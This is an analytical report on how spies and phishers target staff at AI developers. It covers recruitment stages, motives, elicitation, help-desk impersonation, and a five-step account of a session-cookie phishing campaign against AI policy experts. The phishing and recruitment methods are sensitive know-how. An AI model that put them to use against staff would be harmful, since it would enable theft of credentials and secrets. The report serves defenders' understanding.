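# Recruitment and deception of staff as a security threat to AI organisations

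## What AI organisations hold and who can give it away

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, hold secrets that competitors and foreign governments want. An outsider can try to get those secrets through a developer's systems, for instance by exploiting a software flaw. An outsider can also go through its people, by paying an employee, getting an accomplice hired, drawing a researcher out in conversation, or tricking somebody into typing a password on a fake page. Whether a developer is more likely to lose its secrets through its people or its systems affects where its security team should spend its money, because background checks and software patches address different threats.

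OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had security trouble from both outside and inside the company in 2026, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. The security firm Hacktron AI said that in July three of its researchers broke into ChatGPT accounts belonging to several OpenAI employees and reached some of the company's internal systems. In October federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, and prosecutors charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room.

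### Three things worth taking

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, explains why thieves want them. The weights condense the data, methods and computing power that went into training, which reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without paying for that training and without the developer's restrictions and monitoring. The thief still needs the model's architecture, which he may be able to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). By 2024 RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked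 irretrievably.

The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, so copying them without permission is slow and comparatively easy to notice. A company can also keep them in a few guarded places, because most staff who use the model can work through an interface that does not let them copy the weights.

Algorithmic insights are harder to define. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to the 2024 work, defines them as novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Some concern training, such as a new architecture or a better way to clean data. Some improve a model after its main training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people judge the model's answers and developers use those judgements to train it further. Others make a finished model cheaper to run or better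 at its work. The definition excludes weights, raw datasets and anything already public.

Such know-how is very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. That is a factor of 2^(12/8), or roughly 2.8, per year, so a developer with current methods can do nearly three times as much with the same chips as one whose methods are a year old.

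Some insights are large, such as a training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code, but a small one can matter just as much. Participants in RAND's workshop pointed out that even an idea like the transformer's attention mechanism, which modern language models are built on, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. The same training recipe may exist in code, in an internal document and in its developers' memories, and it can leak from any of them. Many people also need to know the recipe, because engineers cannot apply a technique they have not been told about.

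A stolen insight, such as a training recipe, is worth little to a thief who lacks the chips, data and skilled engineers to use it. Liang Wenfeng, chief executive of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told investors that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could supply only 16,000, according to *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*, a July 2026 edition of Transformer's weekly AI briefing. Liang was talking about his own plans, not about theft, but a shortage of chips would also hold back a stolen method. A thief who can't use the insight can still sell it to somebody who can. A buyer with enough chips may get more from a good method than from any single set of weights, because he can apply it to successive generations of models until rivals catch up.

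This difference between weights and insights determines whether a thief needs access to a system or only to a person. Nobody can memorise terabytes, so a thief who wants weights must get access to a machine, either by hacking it or by bribing someone who has a login. For a compact insight, a half-hour conversation with the right researcher may be enough, and no log will record it.

The remaining asset is internal access, meaning the ability to get into a company's code, documents, chat channels, internal tools or meeting rooms. It is valuable mainly as a way to reach the other two assets. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said in the report that The Indian Express carried that the company stored most of its code in a single shared repository, so anyone with access to the code could also see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The amount of material may once have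 deterred some intruders, but AI agents can now sift through it. OpenAI responds that the repository contains neither the weights nor the critical details of its models, and that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict controls.

Even ordinary staff access can reveal a lot. In 2023 an outsider hacked into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4. The company said he had reached only the Slack channels open to all staff, which implies that employees had discussed those details where any colleague could read them. Such access can also reveal information about people. In the recording case, a court filing alleges that the engineer used an AI tool meant for employees to look up which executives were visiting Saudi Arabia and who was likely to meet its ministers.

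### Who counts as an insider

An insider is anyone, including a contractor, with authorised access to an organisation's premises, systems or knowledge. When an outside party is responsible for a loss, an insider can contribute to it in three ways.

A recruited insider knowingly helps an outside party that has persuaded, paid or pressured him. For example, an engineer with gambling debts might copy a design document for a man who has offered to pay them off. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warned in a filing with the US securities regulator before its stock-market listing in November 2026 that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

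An unwitting insider gives away access or information without knowing who benefits. For example, a researcher on a train might explain to a friendly fellow passenger why her team gave up on a certain training method. Intelligence services call this elicitation, which means drawing out protected information in a conversation that seems innocent to the person revealing it. NDTV Profit's *Sex, Bribes And Spies*, citing a Wall Street Journal report, describes a scenario from OpenAI's security briefings in which a stranger befriends an employee at a San Francisco playground, talks about their children and then asks about the employee's job. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* adds that the stranger regularly turns up with a child. The scenario is training material, so it shows that OpenAI fears such approaches but not how often they occur.

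A placed insider takes a job in order to pass on access or information, using either a true or a false identity. For example, a programmer might get hired under a borrowed name and forward his team's documents to the people who wrote his CV. Constantin reports that Anthropic said in its filing that it has been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expects more such attempts.

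An employee who steals on his own initiative belongs to none of these types. He might copy files in his last week to start a company with them. No outsider has approached him, so teaching staff to be wary of strangers will not stop him, although limiting what he can access may. RAND's list of attack methods is less strict, since its heading "bribes and cooperation" covers both people an adversary has paid and disgruntled or ideologically driven employees who already had an agenda.

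Some cases are hard to classify. OpenAI parted with three employees on 1 October 2026 for mishandling sensitive information, and according to Infobae's *OpenAI confirma la salida de tres trabajadores* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential data with an outside AI-safety organisation. They would count as recruited insiders if the organisation persuaded them to do it, even without payment, but not if they acted on their own convictions. OpenAI has not disclosed what the information was or how they mishandled it.

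The engineer in the recording case is also hard to classify. He was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted him for a new AI venture, but prosecutors have charged him under federal recording law, not with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. Calling him a recruited insider would therefore go beyond the charge. NDTV Profit reports that his lawyer calls the allegations "wholly out of character".

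The definition leaves unclear whether former employees count. They lose access on the day they leave but keep what they know, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that many may not realise this knowledge is proprietary.

### RAND's scales of attackers and defences

Attackers who target people and systems have very different resources. RAND sorts their operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and describes five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop attackers in the class with the same number. The budget given for each class is the upper limit for a single operation.

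| Attacker class | People and time | Budget | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person, several days | $1,000 | SL1: likely stops amateur attempts |
| OC2: professionals looking for an easy opening | One person, several weeks | $10,000 | SL2: likely stops most such efforts |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months (an insider has far less, but starts with access) | $1 million | SL3: likely stops syndicates or insiders |
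| OC4: standard operations by leading state-level institutions | 100 people, one year | $10 million | SL4: likely stops most standard operations |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most of them |

RAND makes weaker claims for the higher levels in the table. It says that an SL1 system can "likely" stop amateurs, but for SL5 it says only that a claim of protection is plausible. Each level includes the measures of all lower levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same attackers and five levels but add requirements for insights, so a company could protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thought the weights were the likelier target.

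OC3 unusually puts a single employee in the same class as a criminal group with ten professionals and a million dollars. An insider, such as a senior member of the research team, has much less money and expertise than the syndicate but already has access that the syndicate would have to work to gain. RAND groups them because a robust defence against either takes a comparable level of investment, even though the measures overlap only partly. As a result, a company at SL2 has followed industry best practice throughout but still has no defence designed with insiders in mind, and RAND names insiders as one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

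The OC3 label fits an employee who acts alone better than one who works for a state. RAND's definitions of OC4 and OC5 include specialists in human intelligence gathering (HUMINT, the collection of secrets through people) on the attacking team. An insider whom a government has trained for years and placed in the organisation therefore has the access of an OC3 attacker and the money and patience of a higher class. SL3 may well stop a disgruntled engineer but fail to stop this kind of insider.

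### Counting a case as human or technical

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, whose experts put HUMINT at the top of their concerns, note that an attack campaign will typically chain several methods from different categories. For example, an attacker might deceive an employee into entering her password on a fake login page, then do the rest by technical means. He signs in as her, finds an unpatched server, exploits the flaw to widen his access and copies a folder of research notes.

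How to classify such a case is partly a matter of convention, and the choice can change a tally of attacks. RAND lists bribery, extortion, placement and elicitation under human intelligence (HUMINT), but it lists social engineering, which means deceiving a person into an action that gives an attacker access, under stolen credentials. A tally using RAND's categories would therefore not count the false login page under HUMINT.

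Here, a case counts as human if it needed an employee's cooperation, or an employee's mistake at the time of the attack, and as technical if it needed neither. Without the limit on timing, every breach would count as human, because somebody once wrote the faulty code or forgot the update. The case with the false login page is therefore human, however much hacking followed, while a break-in through an old software flaw is technical. Hacktron's intrusion is also technical, because it went through employees' accounts without any reported help or mistake from them. An employee who steals alone is a human case, but any tally should count such thefts separately, because they don't show how often outsiders recruit or deceive staff.

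The rule raises the count of human cases because it classifies every mixed case as human. A finding that most cases are human would mean that a person was a necessary link in most of them. Many of those cases may also have needed a technical flaw, and fixing that flaw would have stopped them too.

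## How intelligence services win an employee's cooperation

Intelligence services teach their officers to recruit insiders in stages. Burkett's *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, published in the CIA's own journal in 2013, describes the agency's version, which has six stages: spotting, assessing, developing, recruiting, handling, and either passing the agent on or ending contact. The agent is the person the officer recruits, such as an engineer who sells documents to a foreign service. Burkett wrote for recruiters, but security staff can use the same account to work out what a recruiter needs at each stage and where he is likely to fail.

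### The recruitment cycle

Spotting means finding people who could supply what the service's analysts or policymakers want to know. The recruiter needs to learn who works on what, and research companies publish much of this in author lists, conference programmes and staff profiles. The target notices nothing at this stage. Spotting fails when an outsider can't tell who has the knowledge, for instance because a company does not reveal which engineers worked on a new training method. Somebody already helping the service can identify them. The Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the CIA's wartime predecessor, taught its officers that their first recruits would most likely come from existing informants.

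The officer then checks whether each person he has found really has access to the information, and starts to work out what they want, where they are vulnerable and whether they would make a suitable agent. This normally takes conversation, so the target may notice a new acquaintance who is curious about their work, family and complaints about their boss, though plenty of harmless acquaintances are too. This stage fails if the target turns out to have no access or seems unreliable. OSS instructors warned that a bad agent would put a whole organisation at risk.

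Development can take a long time. Burkett describes the officer moving from associate to friend to confidant. Ideally, the target comes to believe the officer is one of the few people who understand him. The officer needs a plausible reason to keep meeting the target. The target would notice favours, praise and a surprising number of shared interests, and later a small request for information. Development fails if the target refuses the request or mentions his new friend to a colleague who finds the friendship odd.

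In the recruitment itself, the officer openly asks the target to cooperate. CIA officers stress to the target that the opportunity will not last, so the target may notice sudden urgency in the friendship. The officer needs to be fairly sure of the answer before asking, because a target who refuses can report him. OSS trainees learned to sound people out with half-suggestions and to leave themselves a way out in case the person refused.

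A recruited agent has to do his ordinary job well enough to keep his access while also carrying out the officer's tasks. Burkett writes that this double life is usually dull and demanding, and that some agents burn out or make so many mistakes that the officer has to suspend contact. To keep an agent working, the officer needs the agent's trust. In Engelsberg Ideas' *The art of agent-running*, the former senior intelligence officer Jerry O'Shea recalls an agent who admitted to being deeply religious in a country that did not allow religion. The two men prayed together, and this became an important part of their relationship. Controlling an agent through money works less well. Burkett quotes Christopher Felix, a post-war operations officer, who saw American officers cut off agents' funds to discipline them and found that this often led to highly unreliable information.

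At the end of the cycle, the officer either hands the agent to a successor or breaks off contact. A handover works only if the agent accepts the new officer's authority, and it can fail if the agent was loyal only to the previous officer. Agents also stop cooperating on their own, for example when they change jobs and lose their access.

### How small favours lead to large ones

An employee who would refuse to sell a training recipe to a stranger may still accept help with a visa, advice on a minor problem or an introduction to a university. Burkett recommends that intelligence officers offer such help early because people feel obliged to repay favours. It also gives the officer a reason to meet the employee again.

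The first request in return is also small. Burkett's classic example is an internal telephone directory, which few employees would consider secret. But it isn't public, and an employee who hands it over has given company information to an outsider. The officer can later present a request for something more sensitive as a continuation of what the two already do. Burkett stresses that this need not involve blackmail, because most people want to behave consistently and will look for reasons why the earlier step was right.

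Small concessions can lead to larger ones. In an extreme example from the Korean War, Chinese interrogators got some American prisoners to say that life in the United States was not perfect, then had them write this down, expand on it and defend it. Through such steps, some of the men eventually claimed on film that they had dropped germ bombs, and many came to believe for a time that they had committed war crimes. This did not work on every prisoner. Employees can also walk away, so the example supports the direction of the effect but doesn't show how strong it would be on them.

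The same steps make the relationship harder to report. At the first dinner the employee has nothing to report. By the time a request worries him, he would have to tell his employer about the dinners, the favours and the directory as well. He may fear for his job even if the officer has never threatened him, and that fear is reasonable if his employer punishes late reports.

### Why people agree to spy

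Intelligence officers traditionally sum up agents' motives with the acronym MICE, for money, ideology, coercion (or compromise) and ego. Pyotr Popov, a Soviet military intelligence officer, sold secrets to the Americans from 1953 to support a wife and a mistress. Ana Montes, a senior analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba out of conviction for more than 16 years, without a salary. Coercion usually means blackmail over sex or a crime. Ego covers the wish to feel important and, in Burkett's use, to take revenge on an employer. Some instructors add a G for grievance.

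Burkett argues that MICE encourages officers to see agents as a set of weaknesses to exploit. He would replace it with RASCLS, an acronym for six principles of influence that the psychologist Robert Cialdini published in 1984. The exchange of small favours relies on two of them, reciprocation and commitment (with consistency). People also tend to comply with somebody who appears to represent a powerful body (authority), and they want an opportunity more when it may soon disappear (scarcity). They are more easily persuaded by people they like (liking), and they take other people's behaviour as a guide to what is correct (social proof). An officer can use social proof by telling a nervous agent that earlier partners did the same thing safely.

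Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who feared bankruptcy, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985 to sell some information for $50,000. He meant to do it only once. Victor Cherkashin, the KGB's counter-intelligence chief at the embassy, recalled in his memoir that he paid Ames, then told him that the KGB's only concern was his safety and suggested that it could protect him better if it knew who might inform on him. Ames wrote down the names of virtually every CIA source in the Soviet Union. He kept spying until his arrest in 1994 and earned an estimated $2.7 million. Money explains why Ames came to the embassy, but he had already received the $50,000 when he wrote the list. The RASCLS model of persuasion offers a reason for why he went further, although a recruiter's memoir may exaggerate the recruiter's skill.

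Data on people whom the authorities identified allow a larger test. In *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, Herbig (2017) studied 209 US citizens for the Defense Department's Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC). Most had been convicted of espionage or related offences. The rest included people who defected or died before trial but against whom there was clear evidence. Coders worked mainly from press reports, books and other open sources, and Herbig grouped the 209 by the year they began.

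| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the study | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Volunteered | 51% | 64% | 59% |
| Recruited by a foreign intelligence service | 39% | 20% | 24% |
| Recruited by a friend or relative | 10% | 16% | 17% |
| Had money as a motive | 60% | 78% | 55% |
| Had divided loyalties | 25% | 24% | 45% |
| Were disgruntled | 25% | 30% | 30% |
| Wanted to please or help somebody | 9% | 16% | 33% |
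| Wanted recognition | 3% | 9% | 27% |
| Wanted thrills | 15% | 14% | 7% |
| Acted under coercion | 10% | 3% | 3% |

The motive rows show the percentage of people who had each motive, calculated from Herbig's counts. They add up to more than 100 per cent because many people had several motives. More than half of the 67 people since 1990 (37) had money among their motives. Money was the sole or main motive for 25 of the 67, and divided loyalties, meaning commitment to another country or cause, for 24. Herbig's executive summary gives 28 per cent for money in this period, but that figure is money's share of all the motives that the coders recorded.

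MICE partly fits these findings. Money and ideology are the most common motives, but coercion is rare and was nobody's main motive after 1979. Burkett writes that CIA training discourages coercion because coerced agents are resentful and do only as much as they must, which may explain why it is rare. MICE also omits the wish to please somebody, which Herbig calls ingratiation and which was a motive for a third of the most recent group. Cialdini's principle of liking fits both this motive and the number of people recruited by friends and relatives.

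Still, these figures do not show that RASCLS works better as a method. Cialdini's experiments dealt with everyday persuasion. In one anecdote, a boy scout offered him a five-dollar circus ticket and then a one-dollar chocolate bar, and he bought two bars although he does not like chocolate. Burkett applies such findings to espionage by analogy and reinterprets old cases, but does not compare how often officers succeed with each approach. MICE lists reasons someone might be open to spying, while RASCLS describes what another person can do to get them to spy and keep them spying. A security team needs both, because an employee's debts call for a different response from an outsider's friendship with that employee.

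Some of the change over time may come from changes in the sample. About 95 per cent of the people in the two earlier groups were involved in classic espionage, meaning passing national security secrets to a foreign government, compared with 78 per cent in the latest group. Prosecutors had begun to bring more cases over leaks, export violations and undeclared work for foreign governments, and Herbig gives this broader mix as one reason for the rise in divided loyalties.

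### Spies who volunteer

Of the 207 people whose route into espionage Herbig could establish, 120 (58 per cent) volunteered. Foreign intelligence services recruited 57 (28 per cent), and friends or relatives recruited the other 30. The friends may sometimes have acted for a service, so the 28 per cent could be somewhat low. Even so, a defence that only teaches employees to recognise approaches by foreign officers would not have covered how most of these people began.

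Volunteers do the spotting and assessing themselves. They know what they can access, decide what it is worth and look for a buyer. Among people in the latest group whose starting method is known, about a quarter began by contacting a foreign embassy. For volunteers, the recruitment cycle starts at the handling stage, as it did with Ames.

Researchers in Project Slammer, a US intelligence programme of the 1980s and 1990s, interviewed and psychologically assessed convicted spies to find out how they think, and also talked to people who had known them. The Intelligence Community Staff's *Project SLAMMER Interim Report* (1990) covers only men, most of them volunteers, and does not give their number. Almost all of them first thought of spying when they were already in a position of trust, so screening them as applicants could not have detected an intention to spy.

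When they began spying, the men saw themselves as special and deserving, and their situation as unsatisfactory. Their options seemed to narrow until espionage looked reasonable. They considered it a victimless crime, separate from their good work in their official jobs. Weak security encouraged them, because they reasoned that an employer who valued the information would have protected it better. Except for the polygraph, they regarded security procedures as an inconvenience rather than an obstacle.

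There were often signs that others could have seen. The men told people close to them what they were doing, and some recruited associates. They explained new wealth or foreign travel with false stories, which those who asked accepted. *Turning a Blind Eye to Spies* (Harper's, 1994) published another Slammer report, on clues that co-workers and supervisors could have noticed. The former counter-intelligence official who leaked the report felt that the CIA and other agencies were ignoring its lessons.

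Some of the men also wanted to stop. They considered going to the authorities but did not know how to do so without being severely punished, and even asking seemed too dangerous. The interim report suggests that agencies consider procedures that would make it easier to come forward. It also notes that those who thought about coming forward were mostly trying to negotiate or to escape stress. They felt remorse only after their arrest, and then mainly about the pain they had caused themselves and their families.

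### The critical path

The Slammer interviews describe a change in a trusted employee, and Shaw and Sellers proposed a general model of such changes in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (2015). As CREST's *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security* summarises the model, a person brings predispositions to the organisation, such as a personality disorder, earlier rule-breaking or risky social contacts. Stress then raises the risk. The person starts to behave in ways that worry colleagues, and the organisation responds badly. The hostile act follows only after that.

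An engineer with a history of breaking rules might lose a promotion, start quarrelling with his team and download documents he has no reason to read. His manager, wanting to avoid a scene, might move him to another group without telling anyone why. A foreign service that approached him would then find a man with a grievance, but he might equally approach the service himself, so the model covers both recruits and volunteers. The steps need not come in a strict order, since a clumsy response by the employer can itself cause stress. Sensible support can interrupt the process.

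Shaw and Sellers drew on academic studies and detailed case reports of insiders who did harm, according to the article's opening, which beSpacific reproduces. Such material can show that the same factors recur among offenders, but not how common those factors are among everyone else. If one employee in ten goes through a divorce, a debt problem or a bitter dispute each year, that is 300 people in a company of 3,000, and very probably none of them is a spy. The model is more useful for deciding whom to help, or when to look again at someone whose behaviour has already caused concern, than for predicting who will betray the company.

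### What the data on convicted spies leave out

All of this evidence comes from people who were caught or otherwise exposed. Herbig acknowledges that there must be more cases that have not been discovered or made public, and these probably differ from the known ones. The FBI is widely reported to watch the entrances of embassies that might buy secrets, so an amateur who walks into one takes a large risk. The authorities stopped 39 per cent of the 1980s group, which included many young military volunteers, before they passed anything on. An agent chosen and trained by a professional officer should be harder to find. The true share of spies who were recruited rather than volunteered may therefore be higher than Herbig's figures suggest.

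The apparent fall in long spying careers has a similar problem. Of those who began before 1980, 37 per cent spied for five years or more, compared with 18 per cent of those who began from 1990. Herbig finds this heartening, but the data exclude anyone who started in 2008, for example, and was still spying undetected in 2015, so they necessarily undercount long careers in the most recent group.

Herbig's sample is also narrow for a company's purposes. The Cato Institute (2021) counted 1,485 identified spies who targeted the government or private organisations on US soil between 1990 and 2019. Herbig's sample for a similar period has 67 people because she includes only American citizens and concentrates on national security cases. A commercial AI laboratory with an international staff may face a different mix of volunteers and recruits, and no comparable study of AI companies exists.

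### Elicitation, seduction and pressure on relatives

Elicitation avoids the hardest parts of the recruitment cycle. The collector still has to find the right person and start a conversation, but he never has to ask anyone to become a spy. The employee doesn't deliberately betray the organisation and usually doesn't know that anything has happened. Studies based on prosecutions therefore include few such cases, and the real number is unknown.

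The experts in the study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for attackers at every level, even amateurs (OC1). The study lists casual conversations, conference presentations and social occasions among the major risks because technical controls alone can't stop a person from talking.

Scientists' habit of discussing their work openly adds to the risk. They present it so that others will question it, and a researcher who refuses to answer looks unhelpful or insecure. Someone after a company's secret can ask the same question as an honest colleague, and may get part of the answer from one speaker and the rest from another. RAND therefore envisages restricting researchers' travel and communication at the two highest security levels, though this would also cut them off from ideas their employer needs.

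People who are used to sharing their work can give away protected information even when no skilled questioner draws it out. John Reece Roth, an emeritus physics professor at the University of Tennessee, led work on plasma technology for military drones under a US Air Force contract that barred foreign nationals from the research. Despite warnings, he insisted on including a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student. He also emailed documents to contacts in China and took other documents there to present findings. A court sentenced him to four years in prison in 2009. Sharing research in these ways is ordinary in academia, but it was an offence in this case. Roth knew the rules, so the case was not one of elicitation.

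An intelligence service can use an employee's friends to elicit information. Tai Shen Kuo, a Taiwanese-born businessman in New Orleans, opened an office in Beijing and met a man who worked with a state-backed friendship association. The man helped Kuo's business, became his handler, and then encouraged him to find out about US views and plans on China from friends with government jobs. Those friends were talking to an American businessman they knew well, so warnings about foreign strangers would not have helped them much.

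Intelligence services can use seduction to gain an employee's trust quickly or to prepare for blackmail. NCISA History (2019) describes the case of Rhodes, an American who worked at the US embassy in Moscow in the early 1950s. He went to a drinking party with two Soviet mechanics and two Soviet women, and woke up next to one of the women. Two weeks later she came to him with two men, one of whom she introduced as her brother. Rhodes, who had a wife and child in the United States, eventually agreed to cooperate. The Soviets paid him between $2,500 and $3,000, and he told them about his earlier training in code work and the habits of other embassy staff, which would have helped them find further targets.

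Rhodes broke off contact when he went home in 1953, which fits Burkett's view that coercion produces poor agents. But he did not report the contact, and the Americans learned of it only in 1957, from a Soviet defector. A court martial convicted Rhodes. Pressure that stops working after a year or two could still be enough for someone who wants only a single file or explanation.

Relatives abroad give a foreign state another form of leverage. Its officials may control a parent's pension, a brother's job or a cousin's permission to travel, so they can offer help or make threats. The employee might comply to protect his family even if he has no sympathy for that government. This is one reason background investigators ask about foreign relatives. Herbig's figures suggest that open coercion is rare among known American cases, although they are weak evidence about employees who hold only foreign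 citizenship.

Treating everyone with family abroad as a suspect would be a mistake. About 60 per cent of the identified spies in a Cato Institute database were born outside the United States, but that is 890 people over thirty years. The country has tens of millions of immigrants, so birthplace is almost useless for judging whether a particular engineer is a spy. Suspicion could also make the problem worse, because an employee who expects to lose his job will hesitate to tell the company that someone has threatened his family.

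### False recruiters and consultancies online

Much of the cycle can now happen online. In a 2026 video described by the law firm Steptoe, Roman Rozhavsky, head of the FBI's counter-intelligence and espionage division, said that virtual recruitment has largely replaced the methods familiar from spy films. Foreign officers and their helpers pose as consulting companies and use AI-generated personas. They may start by asking for a harmless research paper or policy analysis. Later they ask for classified material or a company's proprietary information.

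The steps are the same as with the telephone directory, but a false consultancy gives the officer a better excuse for each one. Companies do pay experts for papers, and a client who liked the first would naturally ask for a more detailed one. The payment creates an obligation, and the officer learns from it whether money interests the author. A researcher who has accepted several fees may find it awkward to explain them to his employer, especially if his contract forbids outside work.

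Approaching employees online is cheap and fairly safe for an intelligence service. An officer can contact many people from his own country, where the FBI cannot arrest him, and he loses little if someone refuses. AI has also removed some of the old warning signs, because it can make the messages and company pages fluent and convincing. The target can still see that he is being offered paid work for a client he cannot verify, on a subject close to his job, with questions that move towards what his employer keeps private.

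An officer who recruits online gives up some of what Burkett considers valuable, such as shared meals and a personal bond that could keep an agent loyal for years. That may not matter to a service that only wants one AI training method. Steptoe's account supports the claim that the FBI considers online recruitment important, but it does not give the number of attempts or successes, so it cannot be used to estimate how often online recruitment works.

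An employee who believes he is advising an ordinary client begins as an unwitting insider. If he later suspects that the client works for an intelligence service and continues for the money, he has become a recruited insider, even though nobody may ever have directly asked him to spy.

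## How outsiders deceive staff into giving access

Recruiting an employee can take months, and the employee may report the recruiter at any stage. An attacker who only needs access can often get it faster by deceiving someone. Even an engineer who would refuse any bribe may open a file from someone posing as a customer who needs help, or type her password into a copy of her usual login page.

The attacker usually gets a working login or control of the employee's computer. What he can reach with it depends on which employee he deceived. An events team account, for example, may give access to little more than calendars and chat channels.

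### Targeted email

Most phishing emails go to large numbers of people. In April 2026, for example, Microsoft (2026) observed emails that posed as warnings from Anthropic about rule violations on the recipient's Claude account. Within three days, the senders had targeted people in more than 2,000 organisations. In spear phishing, the attacker instead picks a few people and writes to them about something that concerns their work.

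*Security Brief*, by the American email security company Proofpoint, describes a campaign of this kind in May 2024. It had fewer than ten targets, all of whom appeared to be directly connected to one leading US AI organisation. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) confirms that the group behind the campaign had written to some of OpenAI's employees. The sender posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help and attached a compressed file. Anyone who opened the document inside would have seen a list of plausible error messages while a hidden program installed itself. That program would have let the attacker run commands on the computer, take screenshots and copy files.

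The attackers asked for contact with "technical personnel", and Proofpoint thought they probably wanted non-public information about generative AI. Traces in the malicious software suggested that the operators spoke Chinese, but Proofpoint had no other intelligence to support this and could not confidently link the campaign to a particular state objective. OpenAI calls the group a suspected China-based adversary.

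A request like this exploits the lack of a set procedure for handling customers' problems. If engineers pass every such message to a support team that opens files on an isolated machine, the attacker gains little even when the engineers believe him. This attempt failed before it reached that stage, because OpenAI's filters kept the emails out of corporate mailboxes. Such filters often stop malicious attachments, since software can inspect the file. But the group also wrote to employees' personal accounts, which a company's filters do not cover, and OpenAI learned of the campaign only through an outside tip.

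Proofpoint did not consider the software sophisticated, and almost all the addresses the group had used across its known campaigns appeared to be public. The attackers probably put most of their effort into choosing the recipients, which a company can't do much to prevent without hiding who works for it.

### Calls to and from the help desk

A company's IT help desk restores access for employees who have lost it, so an attacker may call and pretend to be a locked-out employee. He might say that he has a new phone and can no longer receive login codes. If the help-desk worker believes him, she resets the password and registers his phone for future codes, which gives him access to the account. The real employee has made no mistake and may notice only when their own login stops working.

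An outsider who calls the help desk posing as an employee may gain access if the help desk accepts proof of identity that a stranger can look up. A date of birth, staff number or manager's name may be available in leaked data or on a professional networking site. The attempt usually fails if the help desk ends the call and rings the employee on a number it already has. It can also fail if the system notifies the employee of the account change through their existing phone or email.

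Attackers also pose as the help desk. The consultancy Ankura (2026) summarises a Microsoft report on a campaign that had been active since May 2026. The attackers called employees about passkeys and other login procedures, then sent them to fake Microsoft login pages or got them to authorise access for a device that the attackers controlled. The attackers then registered their own login methods so that they could return, and copied mailbox data and files from the company's cloud storage.

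In this version, the employee cannot reliably tell who is calling, and the caller's reason sounds like ordinary IT work. She can defeat the deception by hanging up and calling the help desk on its internal number. Microsoft found overlaps with known extortion groups, so at least some of these callers probably wanted money. A spy could use the same method, though, and would find the files just as useful.

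### False job offers and invitations to collaborate

Posing as a recruiter gives an attacker a plausible reason to write to a stranger, send her documents and ask her to log in to a website. The employee may keep the offer secret because she doesn't want her manager to know she is considering another job. Many people would therefore read such an offer on a personal account or computer, outside the company's protection. While investigating the group behind the 2024 emails, OpenAI found that accounts linked to it had been used to ask ChatGPT for variations of a job recruitment message. OpenAI did not report who received the message.

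The attacker again obtains a login or control of a computer. People often skip the check of contacting the supposed employer through an address they have found themselves. Many attempts presumably end when the target ignores the message. Others may yield only a personal computer with no route into the company, although old work files and saved passwords on it can still be useful to the attacker.

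A fake invitation to collaborate works in a similar way and is well suited to deceiving researchers and policy specialists, who often receive genuine ones. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility*, published at the start of October 2026, was the first public report on TA419, the company's name for a group it considers aligned with China. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy*, the group had been trying since at least April 2025 to steal logins from staff at think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms in the United States and Japan.

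In February 2026, TA419 posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked a think-tank analyst for feedback on the military use of Claude. From 8 July, it wrote to American AI policy experts posing as Lynne Parker, a former principal deputy director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. It later impersonated the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker.

Help Net Security's *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (2026) explains how the July campaign worked:

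1. The first email contained no malicious link. It invited the target to join an AI policy committee, which did not exist, or to contribute to a Senate committee's report on export controls. A filter that looks for dangerous links would have found nothing.
2. A target who replied received a link to a false page for OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service. By then she was already corresponding with somebody she thought she knew of, and she expected a document.
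3. When she tried to open a document, a login window appeared. It looked like a separate browser window but was a drawing inside the attackers' page.
4. The attackers' server passed everything she typed to Microsoft immediately. The password was right and the one-time code was still valid, so Microsoft accepted the login.
5. The attackers captured the session cookie, a piece of data that marks a browser as already logged in. With it they could use the account without entering the password or code again.

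The one-time code did not help because it shows only that the user has her phone, not that she is on the right website. A passkey would have failed on the fake page, which is why Proofpoint recommends passkeys. It also advises likely targets to verify unexpected invitations through another channel.

Alex Engler, a former White House official who heads a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, received one of the emails in Parker's name. He told Reuters that it felt slightly off (*Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal e-mails from AI experts*, The Straits Times). He asked others in the field and realised the sender was an impostor. Parker said Engler was one of two people who received suspicious messages in her name in early July.

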